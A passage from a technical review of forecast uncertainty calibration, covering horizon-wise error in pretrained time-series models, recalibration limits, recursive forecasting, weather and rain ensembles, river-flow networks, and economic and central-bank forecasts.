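Scoring horizons separately raised the measured error by 40% on average, from 6.9 to 9.7 points. Sundial, whose 80% intervals contained only 40% of outcomes, did worst on every measure.

Some of the increase is due to chance, because each horizon has fewer cases than the pooled data. A perfectly calibrated model would have a horizon-wise error of nearly 5 points with 50 independent forecasts and about 1.5 points with 500. To check whether the differences between horizons were real, the study resampled whole series after shifting their coverage so that every horizon had the same average. In 82% of the cases tested, the gap between horizon-wise and pooled error was larger than chance would explain. Most of the data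 sets had at least 200 forecasts, so chance is unlikely to account for the whole increase.

Pooling can hide large errors, as it did in forecasts of traffic speeds in Seattle. Moirai-Small, a smaller version of the model in the table, forecast hourly speeds over 48 hours with a pooled error of 0.8 points but a horizon-wise error of 9.8 points. Its coverage varied with the time of day and was off by as much as 38 points at some hours. Someone planning deliveries for a particular hour would have faced the full error for that hour.

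Errors that depend on the predicted value can also cancel. When Moirai-Small forecast air pollution, about a quarter of outcomes fell below its 10% quantile in the fifth of cases where that quantile was highest, compared with only 2% in the fifth where it was lowest. The model's high forecasts were often too high and its low forecasts too low. The study found similar patterns with other models and data. Dirkson and Buehner described a similar fault in weather ensembles that exaggerate departures from the long-run average.

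The quantile-conditioned error may still miss faults where coverage falls as the predicted quantile rises, because the method used to estimate it assumes that coverage rises, as in the pollution forecasts. The error can also make a perfect forecast look wrong when the same value occurs very often. For example, solar power at night is always zero, so every quantile of a perfect forecast is zero, and 100% of outcomes are at or below the 10% quantile. However, leaving out data sets with many repeated values hardly changed the average results.

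Longer forecasts had larger errors. On the 21 configurations with tasks of different lengths, the horizon-wise error rose from 7.3 points for tasks averaging 49 steps to 14.4 points for those averaging 737. The gap between horizon-wise and pooled error grew from 1.7 to 4.7 points. The error at the worst horizon rose from 13.0 to 29.7 points, but some of that increase is expected because the worst of 737 values tends to be more extreme than the worst of 49.

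### Why one correction cannot repair every horizon

Recalibration often relabels the quantiles in the same way at every horizon, which can usually correct pooled coverage. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* proves that a shared correction cannot eliminate horizon-wise error if the original errors differ in direction between horizons.

In the two-step example, using a quantile above the 90% one can't reduce coverage at step one, which stays at least 8 points too high. Using a lower one can't increase coverage at step two, which stays at least 8 points too low. Either way, the average coverage error over the two steps is at least 4 points.

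The general proof uses the same idea. At each quantile level, let $S^+$ be the total excess coverage at horizons that have too much, and $S^-$ the total shortfall at horizons that have too little. The horizon gap, which is the horizon-wise error minus the pooled error, equals

$$\Delta_H = \frac{2}{QH}\sum_{\tau}\min\left(S^+_\tau, S^-_\tau\right).$$

Raising the quantile leaves at least $S^+$ of the error, and lowering it leaves at least $S^-$. Any correction therefore leaves a horizon-wise error of at least half of $\Delta_H$.

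A correction can also improve one measure while worsening the other. If the forecasts and outcomes in the example are normally distributed, the single correction that minimizes the horizon-wise error brings coverage to exactly 90% at step two but raises it to 99.8% at step one. The average error falls from 8 to 4.9 points, but pooled coverage rises from its 90% target to 95%. A method that used only pooled coverage would therefore have made no correction.

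The study tested four recalibration methods, fitting them to the earliest 20% of forecasts in each series and testing them on later ones. The results were similar. With isotonic regression, which here fits a rising curve to the observed coverage, the changes were:

| Measure | Average change |
|---|---|
| Pooled error | −37% |
| Horizon-wise error | −19% |
| Quantile-conditioned error | −15% |
| Horizon gap | +24% |

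The horizon gap grew because pooled error fell more than horizon-wise error. Horizon-wise calibration still improved overall, though only in 62% of the combinations of model and data set. The models with the largest pooled errors improved most. Pooled error fell by 51–62% for Chronos-T5, Sundial and TimesFM, but by 9–24% for the Moirai and Chronos-Bolt models. In the Seattle traffic forecasts, recalibration increased the horizon-wise error on later data from 10.5 to 11.7 points.

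Fitting the correction to randomly chosen forecasts instead of the earliest ones reduced pooled error by 67%. Miscalibration probably changes over time, so a correction works better when its data come from the same period as the forecasts it corrects. But a forecaster can't use future outcomes, so the 37% reduction from fitting to the earliest forecasts is more realistic.

A separate correction for each horizon would avoid the limit in the theorem. It would narrow the forecasts at step one and widen them at step two. But each correction would rely on data from only one horizon, so with hundreds of horizons and few past forecasts, it could fit chance differences. One compromise would be to group similar horizons, such as the same hour on different days.

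### How far the two studies conflict

The two studies report similar calibration errors for the models they have in common, although Adler and colleagues call pretrained models well calibrated and the later study describes miscalibration as widespread. TiRex's calibration error averages 5.6 points over the six data sets of Adler and colleagues, compared with a pooled error of 5.0 points over the later study's 55. The figures for Chronos-Bolt are 5.8 and 5.1. The match is only approximate, because the data differ and Adler and colleagues scored each series separately before averaging.

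Much of the disagreement is therefore about how to interpret an error of about 5 points and whether to pool the horizons. Adler and colleagues also found that calibration generally worsened at longer horizons, though on the review data it stayed about the same up to 64 steps.

Chronos-T5 and Sundial, which were also in the later study, did much worse. More than a tenth of outcomes fell below each model's 1% quantile, so both were severely overconfident in the lower tail. Adler and colleagues tested neither model, and the five pretrained models they did test all output quantiles directly. Their finding that such models are not systematically overconfident therefore shouldn't be extended to every pretrained model.

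The type of output doesn't fully explain the difference. Chronos-T5 and TabPFN-TS both divide possible values into ranges and assign a probability to each, but TabPFN-TS had a pooled error of 6.3 points, compared with about 10 for Chronos-T5. The Moirai models in the later study output a mixture of distributions and were among the best calibrated.

An average over many data sets is a poor substitute for a test on similar data when choosing a model. Adler and colleagues' five models all had errors of at most 1.5 points on reviews and at least 15 points on patents. The gap between the best and worst models was much smaller than that on most data sets.

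### When correlation with error falls

Wang, Henderson and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy Vital Sign Forecasting*, measured whether larger stated uncertainty goes with larger errors at each horizon, which coverage doesn't show. The models they tested forecast heart rate, blood pressure and other vital signs in intensive-care patients one, two and three steps ahead. One data set had measurements every minute and the other every hour.

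The correlation between uncertainty and error was lower three steps ahead than one step ahead for all six uncertainty methods on both data sets. With the best method, the correlation fell from 0.43 to 0.37 on the minute-by-minute data and from 0.28 to 0.23 on the hourly data. Wang and colleagues conclude that the methods have difficulty capturing uncertainty at longer horizons.

That may be true, but a perfect forecaster's correlation would also fall if the correct uncertainty varied less between cases. A patient's current condition often matters less at longer horizons, so the correct standard deviations for different patients may become more alike. For single normal errors, this correlation would fall from 0.43 to 0.37 if the coefficient of variation of the standard deviations fell from about 0.39 to 0.31.

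Comparing each correlation with a simulated reference, as Rasmussen and colleagues propose, could separate the two explanations, but it would first require converting the uncertainties into standard deviations. The best method in the study only measures how badly a second network reconstructs the patient's data from the forecasting network's internal representation. A high value suggests that the patient is unlike those in the training data, but it isn't a direct estimate of the likely size of the error.

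### What happens when models feed forecasts back

Many pretrained models can forecast only a limited number of steps at once. To forecast further ahead, they use their own forecasts as input, but feeding back only a point forecast discards its uncertainty. Adler and colleagues measured the effect of two methods meant to preserve that uncertainty.

Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM and Moirai 2.0 forecast 256 steps in blocks of different lengths. With the trajectory method, a model generates 100 possible paths by feeding random values from each block into the next. The branching method, which takes less computation, continues the forecast from each of the nine predicted quantiles. This gives 81 values for each step in the next block, which the method then reduces to nine quantiles again.

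All three models were consistently overconfident with both methods. Shorter blocks made this worse, since a 256-step forecast feeds predictions back into the model 15 times with 16-step blocks but only once with 128-step blocks. With branching and blocks of 16 or 32 steps, the intervals often contained over 15 percentage points fewer outcomes than they should have. The trajectory method was generally better calibrated than branching. TiRex and YingLong, which can forecast all 256 steps without feeding predictions back, tended to do better still and were not significantly overconfident.

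A random walk shows one way that branching understates uncertainty. Suppose the value changes by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 1 in each of two blocks. The correct 90% quantile of the total change after both blocks is 1.8. Branching combines nine quantiles from the first block with nine from the second, and the 90% quantile of the 81 results is only about 1.4. The method weights the nine quantiles equally and includes nothing below the 10% level or above the 90% level, so it cuts off the tails in each round.

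Adler and colleagues describe a different weakness in the trajectory method. The models predict a distribution for each step in a block but not how the steps depend on one another, so the program draws the values independently. Suppose an unexpected event will shift all 64 values in a block by the same amount, with a standard deviation of 1. Independent draws instead scatter the values around the forecast, and their average has a standard deviation of only 0.125. If the model estimates the new level from that average, its forecast for the next block will include almost no uncertainty about the level.

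Adler and colleagues found that longer blocks were better calibrated, although they had expected this problem to be worse with longer blocks. The result suggests that reducing the number of feedback rounds mattered more. They ran the long forecasts on only four of the six data sets because the heart-rate and patent series were too short.

Recursive forecasting is also common in physics, where neural networks called surrogates imitate slow simulations. *TRIE* (Srikishan, Santos and colleagues, 2026) tested surrogates on two chaotic systems with random disturbances, a one-dimensional equation and a two-dimensional fluid flow. Each surrogate learned to predict one step ahead, then forecast further by using its own predictions as inputs.

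They compared dropout, a variance output and a generative model as sources of uncertainty. The generative model learns to draw possible next states, so each path carries forward a different sample. It had the lowest (best) average CRPS in all seven settings where they reported the score. In one setting of the one-dimensional system, the generative model scored 1.47, the variance output 1.49 and dropout 4.02. With stronger disturbances, the scores were 2.17, 2.94 and 5.14, respectively.

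In the fluid flow, the scores of the dropout and variance models rose sharply partway through the forecast and later approached the generative model's score, so an average over the whole forecast understates how much worse they were in the middle. Srikishan and colleagues suspect that these models represent the variance badly and that the resulting errors build up. A variance for each point in the fluid doesn't describe how neighbouring points vary together, just as separate distributions for each time step don't describe how the steps do.

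CRPS also rewards accuracy, so the claim that the generative model is better calibrated needs other evidence. Srikishan and colleagues support it with maps of absolute error and standard deviation for one fluid flow at one time step. The generative model's two maps looked alike, though even a perfect model's maps wouldn't match closely. The other models had some areas with large errors but low predicted uncertainty, and others with small errors but high predicted uncertainty.

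A stronger test is possible because the physics is simulated. Researchers could run the original simulation many times from the same starting state, with different random disturbances, and measure how far the results spread at each step. That spread would be the correct uncertainty at that horizon, and they could compare it with the spread of the surrogate's forecasts.

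## Records from weather, river and economic forecasting

Nobody can rerun the atmosphere or an economy from the same starting state to measure how far the outcomes would spread, so the evidence has to come from long records. Some records contain forecasts an institution issued in operation, and others contain forecasts a new model made for held-out past years. Testing on held-out years is quicker and cheaper, but it doesn't show how the model would have performed in daily use.

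### Weather ensembles from day one to day ten

ECMWF, the European weather centre, runs a physics-based ensemble of 50 forecasts called the IFS ensemble. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (Almeida, Otero and colleagues, 2026) reports how it compares with ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather from observations and a forecast model. The spread-error ratio (the ensemble's spread divided by the RMSE of its mean) was 1.24 one day ahead and later settled just above 1. By this measure, the ensemble overstates its uncertainty by about a quarter on the first day.

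Machine-learned ensembles are newer than physics-based ones. Scher and Messori (2020), in *Ensemble methods for neural network-based weather forecasts*, used past data from 2017 and 2018 to test four ways of turning a single neural network into an ensemble, including dropout, retraining, and random changes to the starting state. The networks were less accurate than physics-based forecasts, but the correlation between their spread and error was comparable. This correlation doesn't measure whether the spread is the right size.

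More recent studies report the ratio itself. In *FourCastNet 3*, Bonev, Kurth and colleagues (2025) tested a 50-member machine-learned ensemble on past data from 2020, with two forecasts a day, and found ratios near 1. The spread was slightly too large for about the first 24 hours and too small until about 200 hours, then gradually approached the right size. The paper also mentions an "initial underdispersion relative to the IFS ensemble", but this may mean only that FourCastNet 3 had less spread than the IFS, since the paper describes the histogram of outcome ranks at six hours as showing too much spread. In the same comparison, Google DeepMind's GenCast had too much spread at most lead times.

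FourCastNet 3 starts from an atmospheric state that a weather centre has already estimated from observations. Almeida and colleagues tested a system that extends the Aardvark Weather model and estimates its own starting state from satellite, station, ship and balloon data. They added random noise to the part of the network that estimates this state, and dropout to the part that then steps the weather forward one day at a time. Seven noise draws with seven dropout runs each gave 49 ensemble members. They tested these on 337 starting dates in 2018, a year they had kept out of training.

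| Ensemble | Status | Ratio at first | Ratio later |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFS | in operation | 1.24 at day 1 | just above 1 |
| GenCast | tested on past data | mostly above 1 | mostly above 1 |
| FourCastNet 3 | tested on past data | slightly above 1 up to 24 hours | below 1 until about 200 hours, then near 1 |
| Extended Aardvark | tested on past data | 0.60 at the start, 1.03 at day 1 | 0.95 at day 5, 0.93 at day 10 |

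The 0.60 is an average over six weather variables, with values from 0.43 for the height of a mid-level pressure surface to 0.68 for north–south wind. Over days one to ten, the ratio averaged 0.96. The correct amount of growth varied a lot between variables. From day one to day ten, the spread roughly doubled for near-ground temperature and grew about fivefold for pressure-surface height, yet each variable's average ratio was between 0.92 and 0.97.

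The good ratio at day one partly results from two offsetting faults. Noise in the starting state accounts for only about 13% of the ensemble's variance, and dropout accounts for the rest. In a control experiment, Almeida and colleagues trained the forecasting part on starting states without noise, so that its dropout could not learn to compensate for missing uncertainty about the start. Dropout then produced less spread, which raised the starting state's share to 25%. Dropout in the main system therefore seems to compensate for too little starting uncertainty. Someone who needs only the total uncertainty can accept this, but the split would be a poor guide to whether better observations or a better model would help more.

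A forecast with a ratio near 1 also isn't necessarily more useful than one with a worse ratio. At day one, the extended Aardvark had a better ratio than the IFS, but its CRPS (a combined measure of accuracy and calibration) was 71% worse. By day ten, the CRPS gap had narrowed to between 9% and 17%.

### How the choice of reference changes the ratio

The "outcome" in these comparisons is itself an estimate, and at short lead times its errors can be almost as large as those of the forecast. Let $\sigma_f$ be the typical error of the forecast, $\sigma_r$ the typical error of the reference data, and $\rho$ the correlation between the two errors. If neither is biased, the measured RMSE satisfies

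$$\mathrm{RMSE}^2 = \sigma_f^2+\sigma_r^2-2\rho\,\sigma_f\sigma_r .$$

Suppose the typical error is 1 degree for a forecast and 0.5 degrees for the reference, and the ensemble spread correctly matches the forecast error at 1 degree. If the two errors are uncorrelated, the measured RMSE is 1.12 degrees and the ratio of spread to RMSE is 0.89. If they have a correlation of 0.6, the RMSE is 0.81 degrees and the ratio is 1.24, the same as for the IFS at day one.

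The numbers are invented, so they don't prove that the IFS spread is correct. But the IFS plausibly shares errors with the reference, ERA5, because both come from the same centre and use many of the same observations. Where ERA5 is too warm, the forecast may be too warm as well, which makes its error look smaller than it is. The choice of reference hardly matters at long lead times. If the typical forecast error is 5 degrees and the reference error is still 0.5, the ratio is between 0.99 and 1.01 for any correlation between the two errors up to about 0.15.

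FourCastNet 3 is an extreme case because it starts from ERA5 and is also scored against ERA5, so its initial error is zero by construction, however wrong ERA5 may be. Bonev and colleagues note that the ensemble includes no uncertainty about the starting state. Its ratio can still be near 1 in this test, but in daily use it would start from an imperfect estimate and would probably have too little spread in the first days. The extended Aardvark doesn't have this advantage because it estimates its starting state from raw observations, and that estimate already differs from ERA5.

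Weather stations provide a more independent check. Almeida and colleagues trained separate versions of their system for station forecasts and found ratios of 0.84 to 0.93 for temperature and 0.80 to 0.97 for wind speed. They suggest adding randomness to the last step, which translates the gridded forecast into station values. Errors in the station measurements would also lower the ratio.

### A rain forecast with growing but insufficient spread

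*Physics-Guided Flow-Map Matching for Precipitation Nowcasting* (Nagashima, Bannai and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that predicts radar images of rain up to 100 minutes ahead. The model was tested with a 16-member ensemble on 8,096 past storm sequences from the United States. The ensemble's spread, which is its stated uncertainty, grew steadily with lead time, as the first of the three common checks requires. But at every lead time the spread was only about 0.43 times the error, so the typical error was more than twice the spread.

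If the errors were unbiased and normal, 90% intervals based on this spread would contain only about 52% of outcomes. Rain errors are far from normal, so the true figure may be quite different, but the U-shaped histogram of outcome ranks also shows severe overconfidence.

Because the ratio is the same at every lead time, multiplying the spread by about 2.3 would correct its average size at all of them. But the ensemble would still be unreliable for heavy rain. The histogram has more outcomes at its upper end, which suggests that the ensemble tends to predict too little rain, and widening the spread wouldn't correct that. At the two heaviest rain thresholds, a single member predicted such rain over an area only about 35% and 20% as large as the observed area. Some of the predicted area was in the wrong place, so the member correctly predicted only about 20% and 9% of the area where such rain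 fell.

Nagashima and colleagues acknowledge that users must recalibrate the ensemble's spread before using it for probabilities. They say that radar-based ensembles, which trade calibration for sharper images, often have too little spread.

### River flows beyond the training record

Errors grew faster than spread in the river forecasts that Gallant and Wilson studied, so a constant factor cannot correct these forecasts. They trained ten neural networks to predict daily flow in 269 western Canadian rivers without dams or other regulation. Each network received a year of daily rainfall and temperature, and features of the river's catchment (the area that drains into it), such as size, slope and glacier cover. The networks differed only in their random starting weights and the order in which they saw the training data.

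The researchers trained the networks on data from 1980–2005, used data from 2006–2012 to decide when to stop training, and tested the networks on 877,729 daily flows from 2013–2022. The networks were not in operational use. Their weather inputs were reconstructions of past weather, so the errors don't include mistakes in weather forecasts. In a typical catchment, the mean squared error was a quarter of the variance of the flow, which is comparable to other models of this kind.

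Gallant and Wilson divided the standard deviation of the errors by the spread, with the usual correction for ensemble size, which gives the inverse of the spread-error ratio. This factor was about 2.1 for the lowest 90% of observed flows and 5.8 for the highest 10%. They then looked at days when the flow exceeded various thresholds from the training years.

| Observed flow compared with 1980–2005 | Days of data, all rivers | Frequency relative to expectation | Error divided by spread |
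|---|---|---|---|
| Above the 90th percentile | 100,974 | 1.15 | 5.7 |
| Above the 95th percentile | 55,212 | 1.26 | 6.8 |
| Above the 99th percentile | 13,295 | 1.51 | 10.4 |
| Above the 99.9th percentile | 2,023 | 2.30 | 14.4 |
| Above the previous maximum | 603 | – | 17.9 |

On days when a river exceeded its highest flow in the training years, the errors were about 18 times the stated uncertainty. Flows high enough to occur on only one day in a thousand in the training years occurred more than twice as often in the test years.

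The factor of 18 should be treated with caution because grouping days by their outcome over-represents those on which the networks predicted too little flow. These days also tend to have a small spread, because spread is usually smaller when predicted flow is lower. The factor is calculated after subtracting the group's average error, which removes the bias but not this selection effect. The 603 days also provide less evidence than 603 independent days would, because one flood can last several days and affect neighbouring rivers.

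Gallant and Wilson therefore repeated the analysis with days grouped by predicted flow, which is known in advance. The average error in the top tenth fell from 1.3 to 0.25 millimetres of water per day. The factor still rose, from 2.1 for the lowest tenth of flows to 4.3 for the highest. Grouping by predicted flow is the sounder way to measure how the problem grows, but they report results only for tenths of the data and not for flows beyond the training record.

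The level of the factor is also hard to interpret. Each network predicts only an average flow, so differences between the networks don't include the noise in the data. Hydrologists usually don't measure river flow directly, but estimate it from the water level using a curve fitted to past measurements, which they have to extend for the largest floods. Errors at high flows are typically 10% to 20%, and larger where the curve is extended. Gallant and Wilson argue that these errors alone can't explain such rapid growth in the factor, but they accept that not all of the growth is due to the model.

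The networks may also share errors. Suppose all ten have a shared error $b$ on a given day, each also has its own random deviation with variance $\sigma_\delta^2$, and noise with variance $s^2$ affects the outcome. The expected squared error of the average of $M$ networks is

$$b^2+\frac{\sigma_\delta^2}{M}+s^2 ,$$

but the variance between the networks estimates only $\sigma_\delta^2$. If all ten predict between 18 and 20 millimetres and the flow is 40, the spread gives no hint of the error. For the factor to equal 1 on average, $b^2+s^2$ would have to match $\sigma_\delta^2$, and nothing in the training makes that happen. All ten networks learned from the same record, so a flood unlike anything in it can mislead them all in the same direction.

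The spread grew at high flows, which gave some warning of larger errors, but it grew too little. Across the lower nine tenths of predicted flow, the typical error grew roughly as the spread to the power 1.30 (95% interval 1.20 to 1.41), so when the spread doubled, the error grew by a factor of about 2.5. Multiplying the spread by 4 would suit high flows but make it almost twice as large as it should be at the lowest ones. Gallant and Wilson recommend a correction that depends on flow. This correction would have to use predicted flow, and there would be few or no past cases to fit it to for conditions beyond the record.

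None of this showed up in the ranking test. The area between the confidence curve and the oracle (the best possible order, based on the actual errors) was only 0.071. The table shows the RMSE left after removing the days ranked worst, as a share of the original RMSE.

| Order of removal | All days, 10% removed | All days, 50% removed | Top tenth of observed flows, 10% removed | Top tenth of observed flows, 50% removed |
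|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest spread first | 29% | 7.5% | 61% | 28% |
| Largest predicted flow first | 35% | 8.5% | 67% | 35% |
| Oracle | 14% | 2.5% | 21% | 6% |

Predicted flow, which is not a measure of uncertainty, ranked the errors almost as well as the spread did. The tenth of days with the largest spread contained 92% of the total squared error, and the tenth with the largest predicted flow contained 89%. Errors measured in millimetres tend to be large when flow is high, so almost any quantity that separates high flows from low ones will do well on this test. An uncertainty estimate should at least beat such a simple alternative, and the spread did so only modestly.

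Pooling the rivers probably also improved the ranking score, because some are much wetter than others. When Gallant and Wilson scored each catchment separately, about nine in ten ranked worse than the pooled score of 0.071. The factor was above 1 in every catchment and slightly higher where the ranking was better (its rank correlation with the area was −0.23, and a smaller area means better ranking). A good ranking therefore did not mean that the uncertainty was the right size.

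### What professional economic forecasters state

Every quarter, the US Survey of Professional Forecasters asks its participants for a point forecast of the year's output growth and inflation, and for the probability that each will fall within each of several ranges. In *Subjective and Ex Post Forecast Uncertainty*, Clements (2012) compared these forecasts with outcomes for 28 target years, from 1983 to 2010. He estimated each forecaster's standard deviation by fitting a distribution to the stated probabilities.

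The table shows the average standard deviation and the average RMSE of individual forecasters, both in percentage points.

| Quarters ahead | Growth: stated | Growth: RMSE | Ratio | Inflation: stated | Inflation: RMSE | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.01 | 1.79 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 6 | 0.95 | 1.63 | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 1.28 |
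| 2 | 0.63 | 0.41 | 1.54 | 0.61 | 0.31 | 1.97 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 1.59 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 2.18 |

The forecasters were overconfident about growth two years ahead and underconfident about both quantities in the last quarters of the target year. Their stated uncertainty increased with the horizon, but much too slowly. For growth, it roughly doubled between horizons of one and eight quarters, while the typical error increased sixfold.

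Clements suggests that forecasters may overlook how much of a year's growth is already settled once the year is under way. Growth from one calendar year to the next is approximately a weighted sum of seven quarterly growth rates, with weights of ¼, ½, ¾, 1, ¾, ½ and ¼, the largest being on the first quarter of the target year. If the quarterly rates were independent and equally variable, the standard deviation would fall to 83% of its value two years ahead in the first-quarter survey, 56% in the second-quarter survey and 15% in the last. Forecasters' stated uncertainty about growth fell only to 75% in the second-quarter survey and 46% in the last.

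The underconfidence at short horizons depends partly on which forecast the intervals are centred on. One quarter ahead, 50% intervals for inflation contained 90% of outcomes when Clements centred them on the point forecasts. When he centred them on the means of the forecasters' own probability distributions, they contained 53%, which is almost exactly right. The point forecasts were more accurate than those means, so the stated uncertainty was too large for the forecasts that most people would quote.

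Overconfidence at long horizons doesn't depend on this choice. Eight quarters ahead, 90% intervals for growth contained 60% or 61% of outcomes. But that figure covers about 650 forecasts of only 28 years, and a recession surprises most forecasters at once. For the group's average forecast at that horizon, the ratio of stated uncertainty to actual error was 0.63. It was 0.85 without the surveys from 2007 onwards, which include the financial crisis. With so few years, a forecaster with correct uncertainty could easily get 0.85 by chance. The evidence of serious overconfidence about growth two years ahead therefore depends heavily on one recession, but the excess uncertainty at short horizons is still there when those surveys are left out.

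Clements also asked whether the more confident forecasters were more accurate. He found little sign of this among the 23 who had made enough forecasts at every horizon. For inflation at longer horizons, the more confident ones were, if anything, less accurate. A weak relationship could easily go undetected in a sample of 23, but the forecasters' stated uncertainty was not a reliable guide to which of them were more accurate.

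### Inflation forecasts from four central banks

Several central banks publish their inflation forecasts as fan charts, whose bands widen as the stated uncertainty grows. Knüppel and Schultefrankenfeld (2018), in *Assessing the uncertainty in central banks' inflation outlooks*, checked the forecasts of four banks by dividing each squared error by the stated variance and testing whether these ratios averaged 1.

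| Central bank | Period | Forecasts, at most | Current quarter | Later quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England | 1998–2016 | 76 | underconfident | mostly overconfident |
| Brazil | 1999–2016 | 69 | overconfident | overconfident, except one quarter ahead |
| Hungary | 2002–2011 | 34 | not overconfident on average | strongly overconfident |
| Sweden | 1999–2006 | 27 | underconfident | overconfident |

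The pattern resembles the one in the US survey, but most of the differences were not statistically significant. The clearest exceptions were England and Sweden, where the uncertainty about the current quarter was significantly too large.

A test result that isn't significant is weak evidence that the stated uncertainty was right. For Hungary, squared errors often averaged more than three times the stated variance, so the typical error was at least 1.7 times the stated standard deviation, yet even this difference wasn't significant. The bank published only 34 forecasts, and those for six quarters ahead overlap so much that the record contains fewer than six separate periods of that length.

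Assessments of the Bank of England's fan charts can depend heavily on the years studied. Earlier studies found the charts too wide. With data up to 2016, Knüppel and Schultefrankenfeld found them slightly too narrow at most horizons. Inflation was harder to predict in the second half of their sample, and the bank raised its stated uncertainty substantially between about 2008 and 2010.

That adjustment counts in the bank's favour. Knüppel and Schultefrankenfeld conclude that changes in the central banks' stated uncertainty tended to go with changes in the size of later errors. The banks' figures were also at least as good as estimates based on the average of past errors and those from a basic statistical model of inflation. In contrast, they cite research in which past errors gave better estimates of uncertainty than survey participants did, especially for inflation.

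The central banks' stated uncertainty almost never fell as the horizon lengthened. This isn't necessarily a strength, because the correct uncertainty can fall with the horizon if economic turbulence tends to fade. The banks' figures fit better with a model in which turbulence doesn't tend to fade.

### Rare events and changing systems

A 28-year record provides little evidence about events expected once in a century. If such an event has a 1% chance each year and the years are independent, there is about a 75% chance that it won't occur in 28 years. In that case, a forecaster who ignored it would look no worse than one who gave it the correct probability. A single occurrence would also be hard to interpret, because it could be bad luck or a sign that the stated probability was too low.

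Collecting more years helps only if the forecasting system stays the same. In 2003, the Bank of England switched to a different measure of inflation, and the Hungarian and Swedish central banks later replaced the methods behind their stated uncertainty. Their old records therefore can't show whether the new methods are better. Weather services can partly avoid this problem by running one fixed version of a model on many past dates. Scher and Messori used such a set from a US ensemble for their comparison. A set like this tests a single system consistently, but many of its forecasts are not the ones people received at the time.

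Machine-learned models can produce forecasts for past dates with very little computing. FourCastNet 3 produces a 15-day forecast in about a minute on one processor. But a fair test can't use the years the model was trained on. Bonev and colleagues trained their model on 1980–2016 and reported its ratios for 2020 alone, and Almeida and colleagues also tested theirs on a single year. One year of global weather provides many ordinary cases, but it may contain few or none of the extremes for which people most need to know the uncertainty.
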